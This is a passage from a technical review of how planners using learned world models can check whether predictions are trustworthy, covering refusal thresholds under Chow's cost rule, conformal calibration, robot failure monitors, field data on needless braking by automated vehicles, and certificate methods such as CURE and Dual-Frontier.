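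In high dimensions a hull excludes nearly all new points, but it worked here with 25 inputs because the solver chooses the point. The solver can always pick one inside the hull and accept a somewhat worse objective value. A robot can also choose its actions, but it can't choose the camera image it starts from. A hull might therefore be a usable limit on a plan's actions even where it is useless as a check on latent states.

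Maragno and colleagues also let the solver go slightly beyond the hull, and true palatability stayed around the required 0.5 for margins up to 0.25. They tested a tighter limit by replacing the single hull with separate hulls around 50 clusters, which excludes the gaps between clusters. This raised the cost by less than 0.25% on average and cut the computing time by 89%.

### More candidates in a learned world model

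In learned world models, the effect of a longer search depends on how well the data cover the actions that matter. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained video models on recordings in which one default action dominated and other actions made up 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the clips. In a simulated task, the planner chose a push to move a block to a target. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

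With 5% of other actions, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. With 0.5%, the same eightfold increase in computation didn't lower regret, which went from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging more rollouts for each candidate didn't help there either, because it reduces random variation but not systematic error.

This is stagnation, whereas Tian and colleagues measured a drop in success. The difference between the two searches could explain why. Kim and colleagues' planner picked a single action from a fixed set, while Tian and colleagues' search refined whole action sequences over repeated rounds and could keep improving a plan's score by increasing its error.

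### Defences

A large enough overestimate can outweigh a penalty, as it did for the sideways yank, but it cannot override a hard limit. However, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show an optimiser that learns from its score which direction to move in. *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design* (2025) reports that the share of generated molecules inside the domain did not rise in every scenario during training, and suggests using a continuous distance instead. A planner can combine a penalty that grows towards the edge of the domain with a hard limit at the edge.

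Limiting the search and staying near the recorded behaviour both rest on a simple bound. Suppose a fraction $p$ of plans drawn from a reference distribution are badly overrated but pass the check. If the planner is never more than $M$ times as likely as that distribution to choose any given plan, then

$$P(\text{planner acts on such a plan}) \le M p.$$

Choosing the best of $N$ samples gives $M = N$. With $p = 0.1\%$, the risk is at most 1% for ten candidates, but for 1,000 candidates the bound is 100%, which is useless.

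Kim and colleagues' planner stays near the data by choosing action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\hat\pi_b(a)\, e^{\hat u(a)/\beta},$$

where $\hat\pi_b(a)$ is how often the action occurs in similar recorded situations, $\hat u(a)$ is its predicted value and $\beta$ sets how closely the planner follows the recordings. If predicted values lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, then $M$ is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, however many actions the planner compares. The price is that an action found in 0.5% of the recordings gets at most about 4% of the planner's choices, even if it is by far the best.

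Allowing only actions that resemble the recorded ones can greatly reduce performance when the recorded behaviour is poor. In Kim and colleagues' tests, imitating the recordings was about as bad as acting at random, because the test scenes required different actions. A method with this restriction had an average regret of 0.68 even with the best coverage, compared with 0.13 for both the standard model and the softer rule.

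Recalibrating the check on plans that the planner selects accounts directly for the effect of the search. Conformal calibration assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases, which is false if only the new ones have gone through a search. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for an optimiser's solutions, but only under the assumption that the selection does not bias the calibration. The solutions met the target rates in experiments, so assuming no selection bias may do little harm in some problems.

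An engineer can avoid the assumption by treating a complete search as one case. For each of many starting situations, the engineer runs the full search at a given threshold, carries out the chosen plan and records whether it was badly overrated. The resulting error rate applies to new situations of the same kind, because they go through the same search. It no longer applies if the threshold, the model or the number of candidates changes, since the planner may then choose different plans. The method also requires trials in which failure is tolerable.

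The number of trials needed is an obstacle. If $n$ selected plans all succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of $q$ for which $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when a control model's score stops rising. This audit needs no trials, but it uses up data that could have improved the main model.

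New data can also improve the model. In the block-pushing task with the poorest coverage, Kim and colleagues added 300 new clips and retrained. Regret fell from 0.73 to 0.29 when the clips showed actions missing from the recordings, to 0.34 when they showed the actions the model ranked best, and to 0.38 when they showed more of the old behaviour. Retraining on the existing clips, with more weight on the actions the planner favours, reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.14 at 5% coverage. It did not help at 0.5%, where there was almost nothing to reweight.

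## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false refusals

Every refusal rule needs a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more bad plans but also more good ones, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a robot arm in a laboratory stops needlessly, somebody loses a minute, but if a car does so on a fast road, the driver behind may hit it.

### The cost rule

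Suppose a plan has a probability $p$ of ending in a harmful error that costs $C_e$, and refusing costs $C_r$ whether or not the plan was good. Acting costs $pC_e$ on average, so it is the cheaper choice if

$$p < \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Under Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on automatic recognition, a robot arm should act when the expected loss from acting is less than the loss from asking a person. If asking takes one minute and rebuilding a fallen Jenga tower takes 20, the arm should act whenever the chance of a collapse is below 5%. If the person needs ten minutes to arrive, the threshold rises to 50%. If asking takes one minute but the falling blocks could do damage that takes 2,000 minutes to repair, the threshold drops to 0.05%. The same world model therefore needs a different threshold in each case.

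The cost of refusing can also change during a task. Stopping before the gripper touches the tower does little harm, but stopping with a block half out may bring the tower down. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which this cost depends on the input. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the cost of refusing must be lower than the cost of guessing, since otherwise always answering is better.

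The rule does not require a precise probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, it is enough to know that a prediction has more than an 80% chance of being right. Chances of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A rough check can therefore work well if it puts most plans on the correct side of the threshold.

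### From a distance to an error rate

Chow's rule requires a probability, so it can't use a distance directly. In the example with eight molecules, the medium molecule had a mean neighbour distance of 3.79, which could correspond to an error rate of 1% or 50%. To find the error rate at each distance, an engineer has to run the planner on held-out problems, group the chosen plans into distance bands and count the harmful errors in each band. Suppose 1,000 trials give the following results, and an error is 20 times as bad as a refusal. The last three columns show what happens if the planner accepts plans in that row's band and all nearer bands.

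| Distance | Plans | Harmful errors | Error rate in the band | Answer rate | Error rate of accepted plans | Total cost, in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 50% | 1.0% | 600 |
| 1 to 2 | 250 | 10 | 4% | 75% | 2.0% | 550 |
| 2 to 3 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 90% | 3.3% | 700 |
| Above 3 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100% | 6.0% | 1,200 |

The limit is 5%, so the planner should accept plans up to a distance of 2. That threshold gives 250 refusals, counted as 1 each, and 15 errors, counted as 20 each, for a total of 550, the lowest in the table. If an error counted only five times as much as a refusal, the limit would be 20% and the best threshold would be 3.

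The failure limit should be applied to each distance band rather than to all accepted plans together. With a threshold of 3, only 3.3% of accepted plans fail, but those between 2 and 3 fail 10% of the time. The overall rate looks acceptable only because the nearer plans fail less often.

Even the best threshold refuses 205 sound plans to stop 45 bad ones. So a high exclusion rate, such as the 42.6% Sahigara and colleagues found for one density check, does not by itself mean the threshold was badly chosen.

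The measured rates are uncertain too. Ten errors in 250 plans are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 7%, so the true rate in the band from 1 to 2 might be above the limit. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and mentions separate thresholds for different classes as a remedy. A planner could similarly use one threshold for free movement and another for contact.

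### Error against answer rate

To compare checks before anyone has settled the costs, engineers plot the error rate of the accepted plans against the answer rate. In the example, the error rate is 1.0% at an answer rate of 50%, 2.0% at 75%, 3.3% at 90%, and 6.0% at 100%, which is the error rate with no check. A check that refused plans at random would give a flat line at 6%, so the drop below that line measures how well a check picks out bad plans. Someone who can tolerate a 2% error rate can read from the curve that the answer rate would be 75%.

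*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from their mass spectra, reports the answer rate at several target error rates and tests on separate data whether the chosen threshold meets the target. Both steps make sense for a planner, because a threshold that looks good on the data used to choose it may do worse on new problems.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this measure, partly because it mixes the quality of the check with the accuracy of the model. The area in the example is about 0.017. A more accurate model, with an error rate of 1.5%, would have an area of 0.015 even if its check refused at random, so its check would appear to be better.

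The curve also has diminishing returns. Refusing the most distant 100 plans avoids 30 errors, but in the next band each 100 refusals avoid only ten, and in the band after that only four. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result that, if errors are counted as a share of all cases, the slope of the trade-off between errors and refusals equals the rejection threshold. In other words, it is worth refusing more plans until the next refusal would avoid less harm than it causes.

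### How false refusals add up over a plan

Suppose a planner discards any plan with a flagged step, and its check wrongly flags each sound step independently with probability $f$. It then refuses a share $1 - (1-f)^T$ of sound $T$-step plans. With $f = 5\%$ and 32 steps, this is 81%. To refuse only 5% of sound 32-step plans, the check can wrongly flag about 0.16% of sound steps. Real flags tend to come in runs, because neighbouring steps have similar latent states, so the actual share is often lower than 81%, though it can't be lower than 5% if every step has a 5% chance of a flag.

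Discarding one sound plan does little harm if the planner has thousands of others. The robot stops only when every candidate fails the applicability check, which is most likely when a single cause affects them all, such as a new lamp that shifts every latent state. Needless stops can also add up. A robot that plans once a second, with a 0.1% chance of a needless stop each time, will stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour on average.

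### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for a chosen rate of false refusals without assuming any particular distribution of scores. For whole runs, it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ recordings of sound runs that played no part in training.
2. Compute the check's score at every step and keep the highest score in each recording.
3. Choose the acceptable share $\alpha$ of false refusals.
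4. Sort the $n$ highest scores and use the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold.

With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new sound run comes from the same source as the recordings, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing in one of the five places above the threshold.

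Setting a threshold for a 5% false refusal rate takes at least 19 recordings, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest of their scores. The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings, so with only 19 there is a 14% chance that the threshold will produce false refusals in more than 10% of sound runs.

Using the highest score in each run avoids the multiplication over steps, but *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach conservative. If scores normally rise while a robot grasps something, a threshold high enough to allow the grasp may miss a problem during free movement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a threshold that varies over time. The method uses 30% of the calibration runs to find the average score at each step and the other 70% to determine how far above that average a sound run may go.

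Seo and colleagues calibrate UNISafe by whole recordings because the steps within one recording depend on each other. They score a 100-step recording by its 95th smallest uncertainty instead of its highest, then apply the ranking in step 4 to these scores. This makes the threshold less sensitive to isolated spikes, but a familiar run can have up to 5% of its steps above the threshold and still count as correctly recognised. That may be acceptable for a filter that briefly replaces an action. But if a rule discards a plan at the first flagged step, this calibration gives no useful limit on the share of sound plans refused, so the engineer should use the highest score.

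The calibration runs must also resemble the cases in which the check will be used. If an engineer calibrates on encoded camera images but applies the check to imagined states, prediction errors in the rollout can raise the scores and cause more refusals than planned. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* states that its guarantee holds only approximately when the robot attempts tasks absent from the calibration data.

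A guarantee like UNISafe's limits false refusals but not false acceptances. A check that scored each run at random could meet a 5% false-refusal target exactly, but it would refuse only 5% of the bad runs.

### A monitor for a cable-handling robot

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested such a calibration on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. The researchers trained a small world model only on successful runs. They smoothed the model's predicted uncertainty about the next latent state over time and used the highest value in each run as that run's score.

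They set the threshold to pass 85% of sound runs. The table compares several scores calibrated in this way, averaged over 32 random divisions of the data:

| Score | Sound runs passed | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Density of the latent state | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar latent state | 80.7% | 55.2% |
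| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |
| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

Every score had the same target, but the share of failures caught ranged from 25% to 95%. The best monitor raised a false alarm in about one in eight sound runs. A remote operator might accept that rate if a false alarm only means looking at the screen.

These rates come from very little data. Each split had seven sound runs for calibration, seven for testing and nine failures, so a single false alarm changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The best monitor's 87.9% has a standard deviation of 17 points. With seven calibration runs and a 15% target, step 4 above selects the highest of the seven scores. An ordinary 85th percentile would lie just above the second-highest score and cause false alarms in nearly 25% of sound runs. Ward and colleagues attribute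 the gaps between target and result mainly to the small data set.

They also warn that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may set off the monitor. In one recording, the uncertainty rose during grasp attempts that the operator abandoned without dropping anything. Such attempts were rare in the training data, so the monitor correctly detected something unusual, but stopping the robot would have achieved nothing.

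### When alarms cost more than they save

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms a monitor can raise and still be worth using. It studies simulated robot arms whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. After an alarm, somebody resets the scene and the robot starts again. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful attempt. All the failures were timeouts after 220 steps, so an alarm could save only the time left in an attempt that was going to fail.

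Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures that set off the alarm, $S$ the average saving from a correct alarm and $F$ the average cost of a false one. The alarms pay for themselves if the share of successful attempts they interrupt is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{F}.$$

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. For the first policy, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of those failures. A correct alarm saved 87 steps on average, equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm added the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because it required a reset and a new attempt. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones, and the break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ was only 1.0%. The threshold targeted 5% false alarms, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. With the monitor, a completed task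 took the equivalent of 0.38 resets on average, up from 0.30 without it.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the start would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate reached 26.5% on held-out tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost instead, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test data.

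These results depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. If every failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came in time to prevent it, the formula would allow false alarms in about 11% of successful attempts, and the first monitor would be worth using. But its alarms came at step 133 on average. In the attempts where a simple recovery routine could have given the robot a reasonable chance, the routine typically had to start by step 64.

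Responding to alarms with a recovery routine instead of a reset helped more than improving the threshold. The routine pulls the arm back and lets the policy continue, and the added cost was 3 to 13 times smaller than with a reset. Monitors were also more useful for unreliable policies. One monitor did lower the total cost for a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

Frequent interventions don't necessarily make a system safer. Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe, which reduced failures but increased timeouts, alongside a fallback trained to be pessimistic in general, without an uncertainty score. The fallback replaced 55% of the robot's actions, but the blocks still fell in 41% of runs, as often as with no filter, and timeouts rose from 1% to 12%.

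### Needless braking and stopping on the road

Automated vehicles provide field data on a much larger scale. The incidents involve whole driving systems rather than domain checks, but a needless stop has similar consequences whatever triggers it.

In June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA (2026)) closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas that sometimes braked for no apparent reason. It received 1,182 complaints directly and counted about 25,900 reports in all. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and by 2025 new reports had fallen to 19 a year. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the low demonstrated hazard but did not rule out a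 defect.

Other fleets did have crashes. NHTSA recorded 7,632 reports of hard braking for Cruise's 1,194 vehicles, including ten crashes with four injuries. It also linked sudden braking in Zoox's 258 vehicles to four crashes and three injuries, and Zoox issued a recall.

The Cruise figures amount to one crash per 760 reports, or 0.13%. If a crash caused by braking is as bad as one that braking prevents, the cost rule justifies hard braking only when the chance of a crash without it exceeds about 0.13%. That threshold is easy to exceed when something may be in the road, but phantom braking doesn't meet it because there is nothing to hit. The estimate is rough because it depends on which braking events were reported.

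Asking a person can also fail as a fallback. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. According to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

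In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Many of these stops were probably unnecessary in hindsight, though that doesn't prove that skipping the confirmation would have been safe. San Francisco reported three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. According to Axios's *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

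Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can handle 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if a power cut raises the number to 40, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits another ten. The harm from a refusal therefore depends on how many other vehicles are refusing at the same time, and an engineer who measured it on an ordinary day would set the threshold too strictly for a blackout.

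### What a system cannot learn if it always refuses

A false refusal can also perpetuate itself. If a robot never tries hard pulls on loose blocks, it records no data on them, and the check will keep refusing those pulls even if the model predicts them well. A robot that merely stops gets no new data from a refusal, unlike the atomic simulations.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured a related effect in a simulated software project. The project's state includes the backlog, the number of bugs and the "debt" from rushed work. A learner had to identify the project's true rule among 108 candidates by observing transitions. When it chose actions at random, it never identified two of the five rules tested, because they differed from the alternatives only at levels of debt that random actions rarely reached. When it chose actions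 to distinguish between the remaining candidates, it identified all five, after 11.2 transitions on average. A planner confined to familiar states could fail to identify the true rule for the same reason as the random learner.

The threshold rule can also account for what the robot learns by acting. If that information is worth $V$, acting is worthwhile when $pC_e < C_r + V$. In the Jenga example, with a one-minute refusal and a 20-minute collapse, information worth another minute would raise the limit on $p$ from 5% to 10%. Seo and colleagues suggest safe exploration as future work, using the uncertainty score to direct the robot to useful data. That requires a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a practice tower.

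### The cost of never refusing

The same software project also provides a test of planning without any refusal rule. Schwoebel and colleagues gave a planner different models of the project and carried out its choices in the true simulator for 12 steps. The score was the amount of work shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning with verified program code | 7.5 |
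| Planning with the true simulator | 7.5 |
| Simple heuristic without a model | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model as the simulator | 0.0 |

The language model predicted each next state from a description of the rules, and nobody verified its predictions before the planner used them. The planner did worse than acting at random. Part of the problem may have been formatting, because the software treated any reply it could not parse as "nothing happens". The score therefore reflects both wrong predictions and unreadable replies. The planner also looked only two steps ahead with the language model, compared with three for the code and the true simulator, because each episode already took 86 seconds.

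Models trained on numerical data failed in similar ways, and formatting cannot explain those failures. In a separate comparison, each model learned from 10,000 recorded transitions. Planning with a small neural network scored −2.6 and planning with a linear model scored −7.4, while planning with a model that looked up the nearest recorded transition scored 5.7. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the negative scores to planning that led into states missing from the training data.

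The scores in the table can also set a threshold. Suppose a planner has a simulator that may be as good as the verified code or as bad as the language model, and falls back on the heuristic if it refuses to use the simulator. Refusing scores $7.5 - 5.0 = 2.5$ points lower than using a good simulator, and using a bad one scores 7.5 points lower. The planner should therefore use the simulator only if the chance that the simulator is bad is below one third. If the fallback were random actions, refusing would score 3.7 points lower and the limit would rise to about one half.

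## Checks based on model disagreement and on the decision itself

Even a well-chosen threshold works poorly if the score barely separates good predictions from bad ones. Besides distance to the training data, an engineer can measure how much several models disagree about a prediction, or how close a classifier is to changing its answer. Newer methods, called certificates, estimate whether the planner's choice would still be good if the model were wrong by a plausible amount.

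### Distance and disagreement in toxicity models

*Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (Tetko, Sushko and colleagues, 2008) compared 14 scores on models of toxicity to a single-celled freshwater organism. Five research groups had built eleven models from the same 644 chemicals, and the average of the eleven was used as a twelfth. Some scores, such as leverage and nearest-neighbour distance, used only the inputs. Others used the standard deviation of the predictions within an ensemble. A score computed with one model can also rank the predictions of another, so the researchers tried every score on every model.

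They sorted 449 new chemicals by each score, divided them into groups and tested whether errors were larger in the groups with higher scores. The table shows the average rank of some of the scores across the twelve models, where 1 is the best and 14 the worst.

| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the eleven models | 1.1 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble of 100 neural networks | 2.5 |
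| Disagreement within an ensemble of 542 nearest-neighbour models | 4.1 |
| Best nearest-neighbour distance | 5.4 |
| Leverage in a partial least squares model | 6.3 |
| Leverage in an ordinary linear model | 11.1 |

Disagreement predicted error better than leverage did, even for the ordinary linear model, the kind for which leverage is designed. That model's typical error rose from 0.50 log units in the lowest-leverage group to 0.66 in the highest, but from 0.36 to 1.2 when predictions were grouped by disagreement among the eleven models.

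A refusal rule has to work before the errors are known, so Tetko and colleagues also fitted the relation between score and error on the training chemicals and used it to predict the size of errors on new ones. Disagreement then had a smaller lead. Disagreement within the neural network ensemble still came first, with an average rank of 5.0, but leverage in the partial least squares model was close behind at 5.7. Disagreement among the eleven models fell to joint last. It predicted a typical error of 0.65 log units on the first group of new chemicals, where the actual average was 0.49. A score that exaggerates errors can still rank predictions, but the cost rule for choosing a threshold requires the actual chance of an error.

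The researchers then applied the neural network ensemble to 48,774 industrial chemicals from a European inventory. Its members disagreed by more than one log unit on over a quarter of them, but on only two chemicals in the training set. Such disagreement is a good reason to refuse, but two examples are too few to calibrate how large the errors would be.

### A benchmark of ten data sets

*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compares seven scores based on distance or similarity to the training molecules with scores produced by the classifiers themselves. This broader comparison covers ten data sets and six kinds of classifier. Most of the classifiers' own scores estimate the probability that the predicted class is right, which falls towards 50% near the decision boundary, where a classifier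 switches from one answer to the other.

No distance score beat a classifier's own score on any of the ten data sets, though some tied. For random forests, the estimated class probability ranked predictions significantly better than chance on all ten, and the best distance score did so on five. A 2010 study led by Iurii Sushko had already found that scores computed without the classifier were weaker, but it used only one data set.

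The size of the advantage varied. On 6,512 molecules tested for causing mutations, a random ordering of the forest's predictions would have had an AUROC of 0.80, because the predicted classes alone carry that much information. The best distance score reached 0.81, the class probability reached 0.87, and a perfect ordering would have reached 0.96. Weak classifiers also give weak estimates of their own reliability, and none of the scores helped much on a liver toxicity data set where the classifiers were poor.

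Ensemble disagreement did slightly worse here than the class probability. Klingspohn and colleagues note that this differs from the prediction of continuous values, where an average prediction doesn't indicate its own reliability and the spread is the usual measure. The continuous case includes world models that predict latent coordinates, while the classifier result is relevant to networks that classify latent states as failures.

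The benchmark favours the classifiers' own scores in one respect. Klingspohn and colleagues split most of the data sets at random, so few test molecules differed much from the training molecules. A planner's search can move much further from the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Klingspohn and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing novelty detection from confidence estimation. A distance check would refuse a molecule that is far from all the training molecules, even if it lies well on the correct side of the decision boundary and is therefore easy to classify. The same check would accept a molecule with many close neighbours, even if it is hard to classify because half of them are toxic and half harmless.

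Similarly, for a robot arm pulling blocks from a tower, a pull slower than any in the recordings is unfamiliar but probably safe. A medium pull on a moderately tight block may resemble hundreds of recorded pulls, half of which brought the tower down. Signals from the models also did better in the tests of world models described earlier, where UNISafe's ensemble recognised unsafe states better than density did and the runtime signals for hallucination outperformed nearest-neighbour distance.

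However, these signals can fail far from the data. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a pull is safe as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}},$$

and all the training pulls have $x$ between −2 and 2. At the edge of the data, at $x = 2$, the probability is 98%. At $x = 5$, where there are no data at all, it is 99.995%. The classifier is most confident where it has the least evidence, because $x = 5$ is far from the decision boundary at 0. An ensemble of such classifiers could agree almost perfectly there and be wrong.

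A search makes this more likely, because it can look for confident predictions. *PROFIS*, a method for designing drug molecules, searches a latent space for molecules that a classifier confidently labels as active. Because the search maximises the classifier's confidence, that confidence can't serve as an independent check, so the method measures similarity to the three nearest training molecules instead. The same reasoning supports keeping a distance check alongside the confidence score in a planner that maximises a predicted chance of success.

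### CURE: predicted gain minus possible error

Neither distance nor disagreement accounts for what the planner would do otherwise. A large model error is harmless if one action is better than the others by an even larger margin. Kim and colleagues built this comparison of error and margin into a certificate, which they use in a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore).

In each scene $x$, the planner $\pi$ chooses from a fixed set of actions. The model predicts a value $\hat u(x,b)$ for action $b$, and $\hat u_\pi(x)$ is the predicted value of what the planner does. The certificate compares the planner with the simple rule of always taking action $b$:

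$$\text{Cert}_b = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big]}_{\text{predicted gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\hat\varepsilon}_{\text{model error}} \times \underbrace{\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert}_{\text{difference in support}}.$$

The model error $\hat\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the predicted values, which the researchers estimate from held-out recordings. They first subtract the average error over all actions in a scene, because a model that overrates every pull by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

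The support weight is

$$\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, meaning how often the recordings contain each action in such a scene. If the planner always yanks where 5% of the recordings show a yank, the weight for a yank is 20. The vertical bars denote the root mean square over the recordings. In a single scene where the planner is certain to choose action $c$, the last factor becomes

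$$\lVert \alpha_b - \alpha_c \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi_b(b)} + \frac{1}{\pi_b(c)}},$$

which closely resembles the penalty $\sqrt{1/N(a)}$ that Jin and colleagues subtract for rarely tried actions.

The model error has to be multiplied by the difference in support because an average can hide a large error on a rare action. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and all of it comes from one action. If that action makes up 5% of the recordings, the error on it is $0.05/\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$. If it makes up 0.5%, the error is 0.71.

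As with Jin and colleagues' penalty, a longer search cannot find an exception to the bound, provided that $\hat\varepsilon$ and the weights are right.

Kim and colleagues certify a model if $\text{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every action $b$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance. Always taking the same action would then beat the planner by no more than $\tau$. This is a modest standard when the best action changes from scene to scene, so they also compute the certificate for each scene separately. The per-scene version covers only actions with enough support, so it can't rule out that an action missing from the recordings would be much better.

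### What CURE achieved

On Language-Table, the simulated block-pushing task described earlier, 22% of the planner's decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest (a random action averages 1). Results were nearly the same on a contact task with a simulated arm, at 0.07 and 0.38. When Kim and colleagues instead trusted the 22% of decisions whose predicted videos were closest to the real ones pixel by pixel, those decisions had higher regret than the rest, 0.49 compared with 0.26.

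Some of the separation comes from pooling models with different training data. The certificate passed 4% of decisions when non-default actions made up 0.5% of the recordings, 25% when they made up 5%, and 37% when they made up 25%. It therefore partly distinguishes well-trained models from badly trained ones. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 over all decisions but only −0.40 among the decisions of a single model. The weaker correlation applies to a robot with one model, though it is still useful.

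Refusing all the uncertified decisions could do more harm than good. Those decisions had a regret of 0.38, far better than random, whereas copying the recorded behaviour had an average regret of at least 0.96 across four tasks. A robot that used the recorded behaviour as its fallback would have done worse on most of those decisions. When a certificate fails, CURE collects recordings of the poorly supported actions. If the leading actions have support but their predicted values differ by no more than $2\hat\varepsilon$, it runs more rollouts instead.

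The same experiments compared penalties for poor support with penalties for disagreement. The table shows average regret over the four tasks. At 0.5%, every method also had the 300 new recordings that CURE collected.

| Method | Other actions 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Lower bound based on how often each action was recorded | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
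| Penalty for spread between one model's rollouts | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten world models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, without its extra rollouts | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |

The ordinary planner already stays close to the recorded behaviour, and adding a penalty for rare actions made it worse. Using ten models helped a little but required ten times as much training. CURE's lead at 5% comes from reweighting the training data rather than from refusing anything, so these results support using the certificate to improve a model more than using it as a refusal rule.

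### Dual-Frontier: an advantage larger than the error bound

Zhu and colleagues compare a candidate plan with a reference behaviour, such as the robot's usual policy. Their rule, Dual-Frontier, allows the candidate only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0.$$

$S$ is the candidate's predicted advantage, $B$ bounds how far model errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of rollouts. If the candidate fails, the robot keeps its reference behaviour. If the predicted advantage is promising but smaller than the error bound, the engineer collects evidence about that comparison.

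The bound grows quickly with the length of the plan. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R$, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The predicted value of an $H$-step plan can then be wrong by up to

$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R\,\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $R = 1$, this is 0.45 for ten steps and 4.35 for thirty. The predicted returns of the candidate and the reference can each be off by this much, so a thirty-step candidate needs a predicted advantage of more than 8.7 when the highest possible return is 30. Few plans will meet that standard, so the practical version estimates $B$ from held-out cases instead.

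### Why accuracy alone can't certify a choice

Zhu and colleagues use two small examples to prove that tiny errors can reverse a choice while huge ones may not matter. In one example, one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds slightly less often, say 49%. A model that predicts 51% for the second action is wrong by only two percentage points but ranks the two in the wrong order. The gap between the actions can be arbitrarily small, and the loss from choosing the wrong one shrinks with it, so a single reversal of this kind does little harm.

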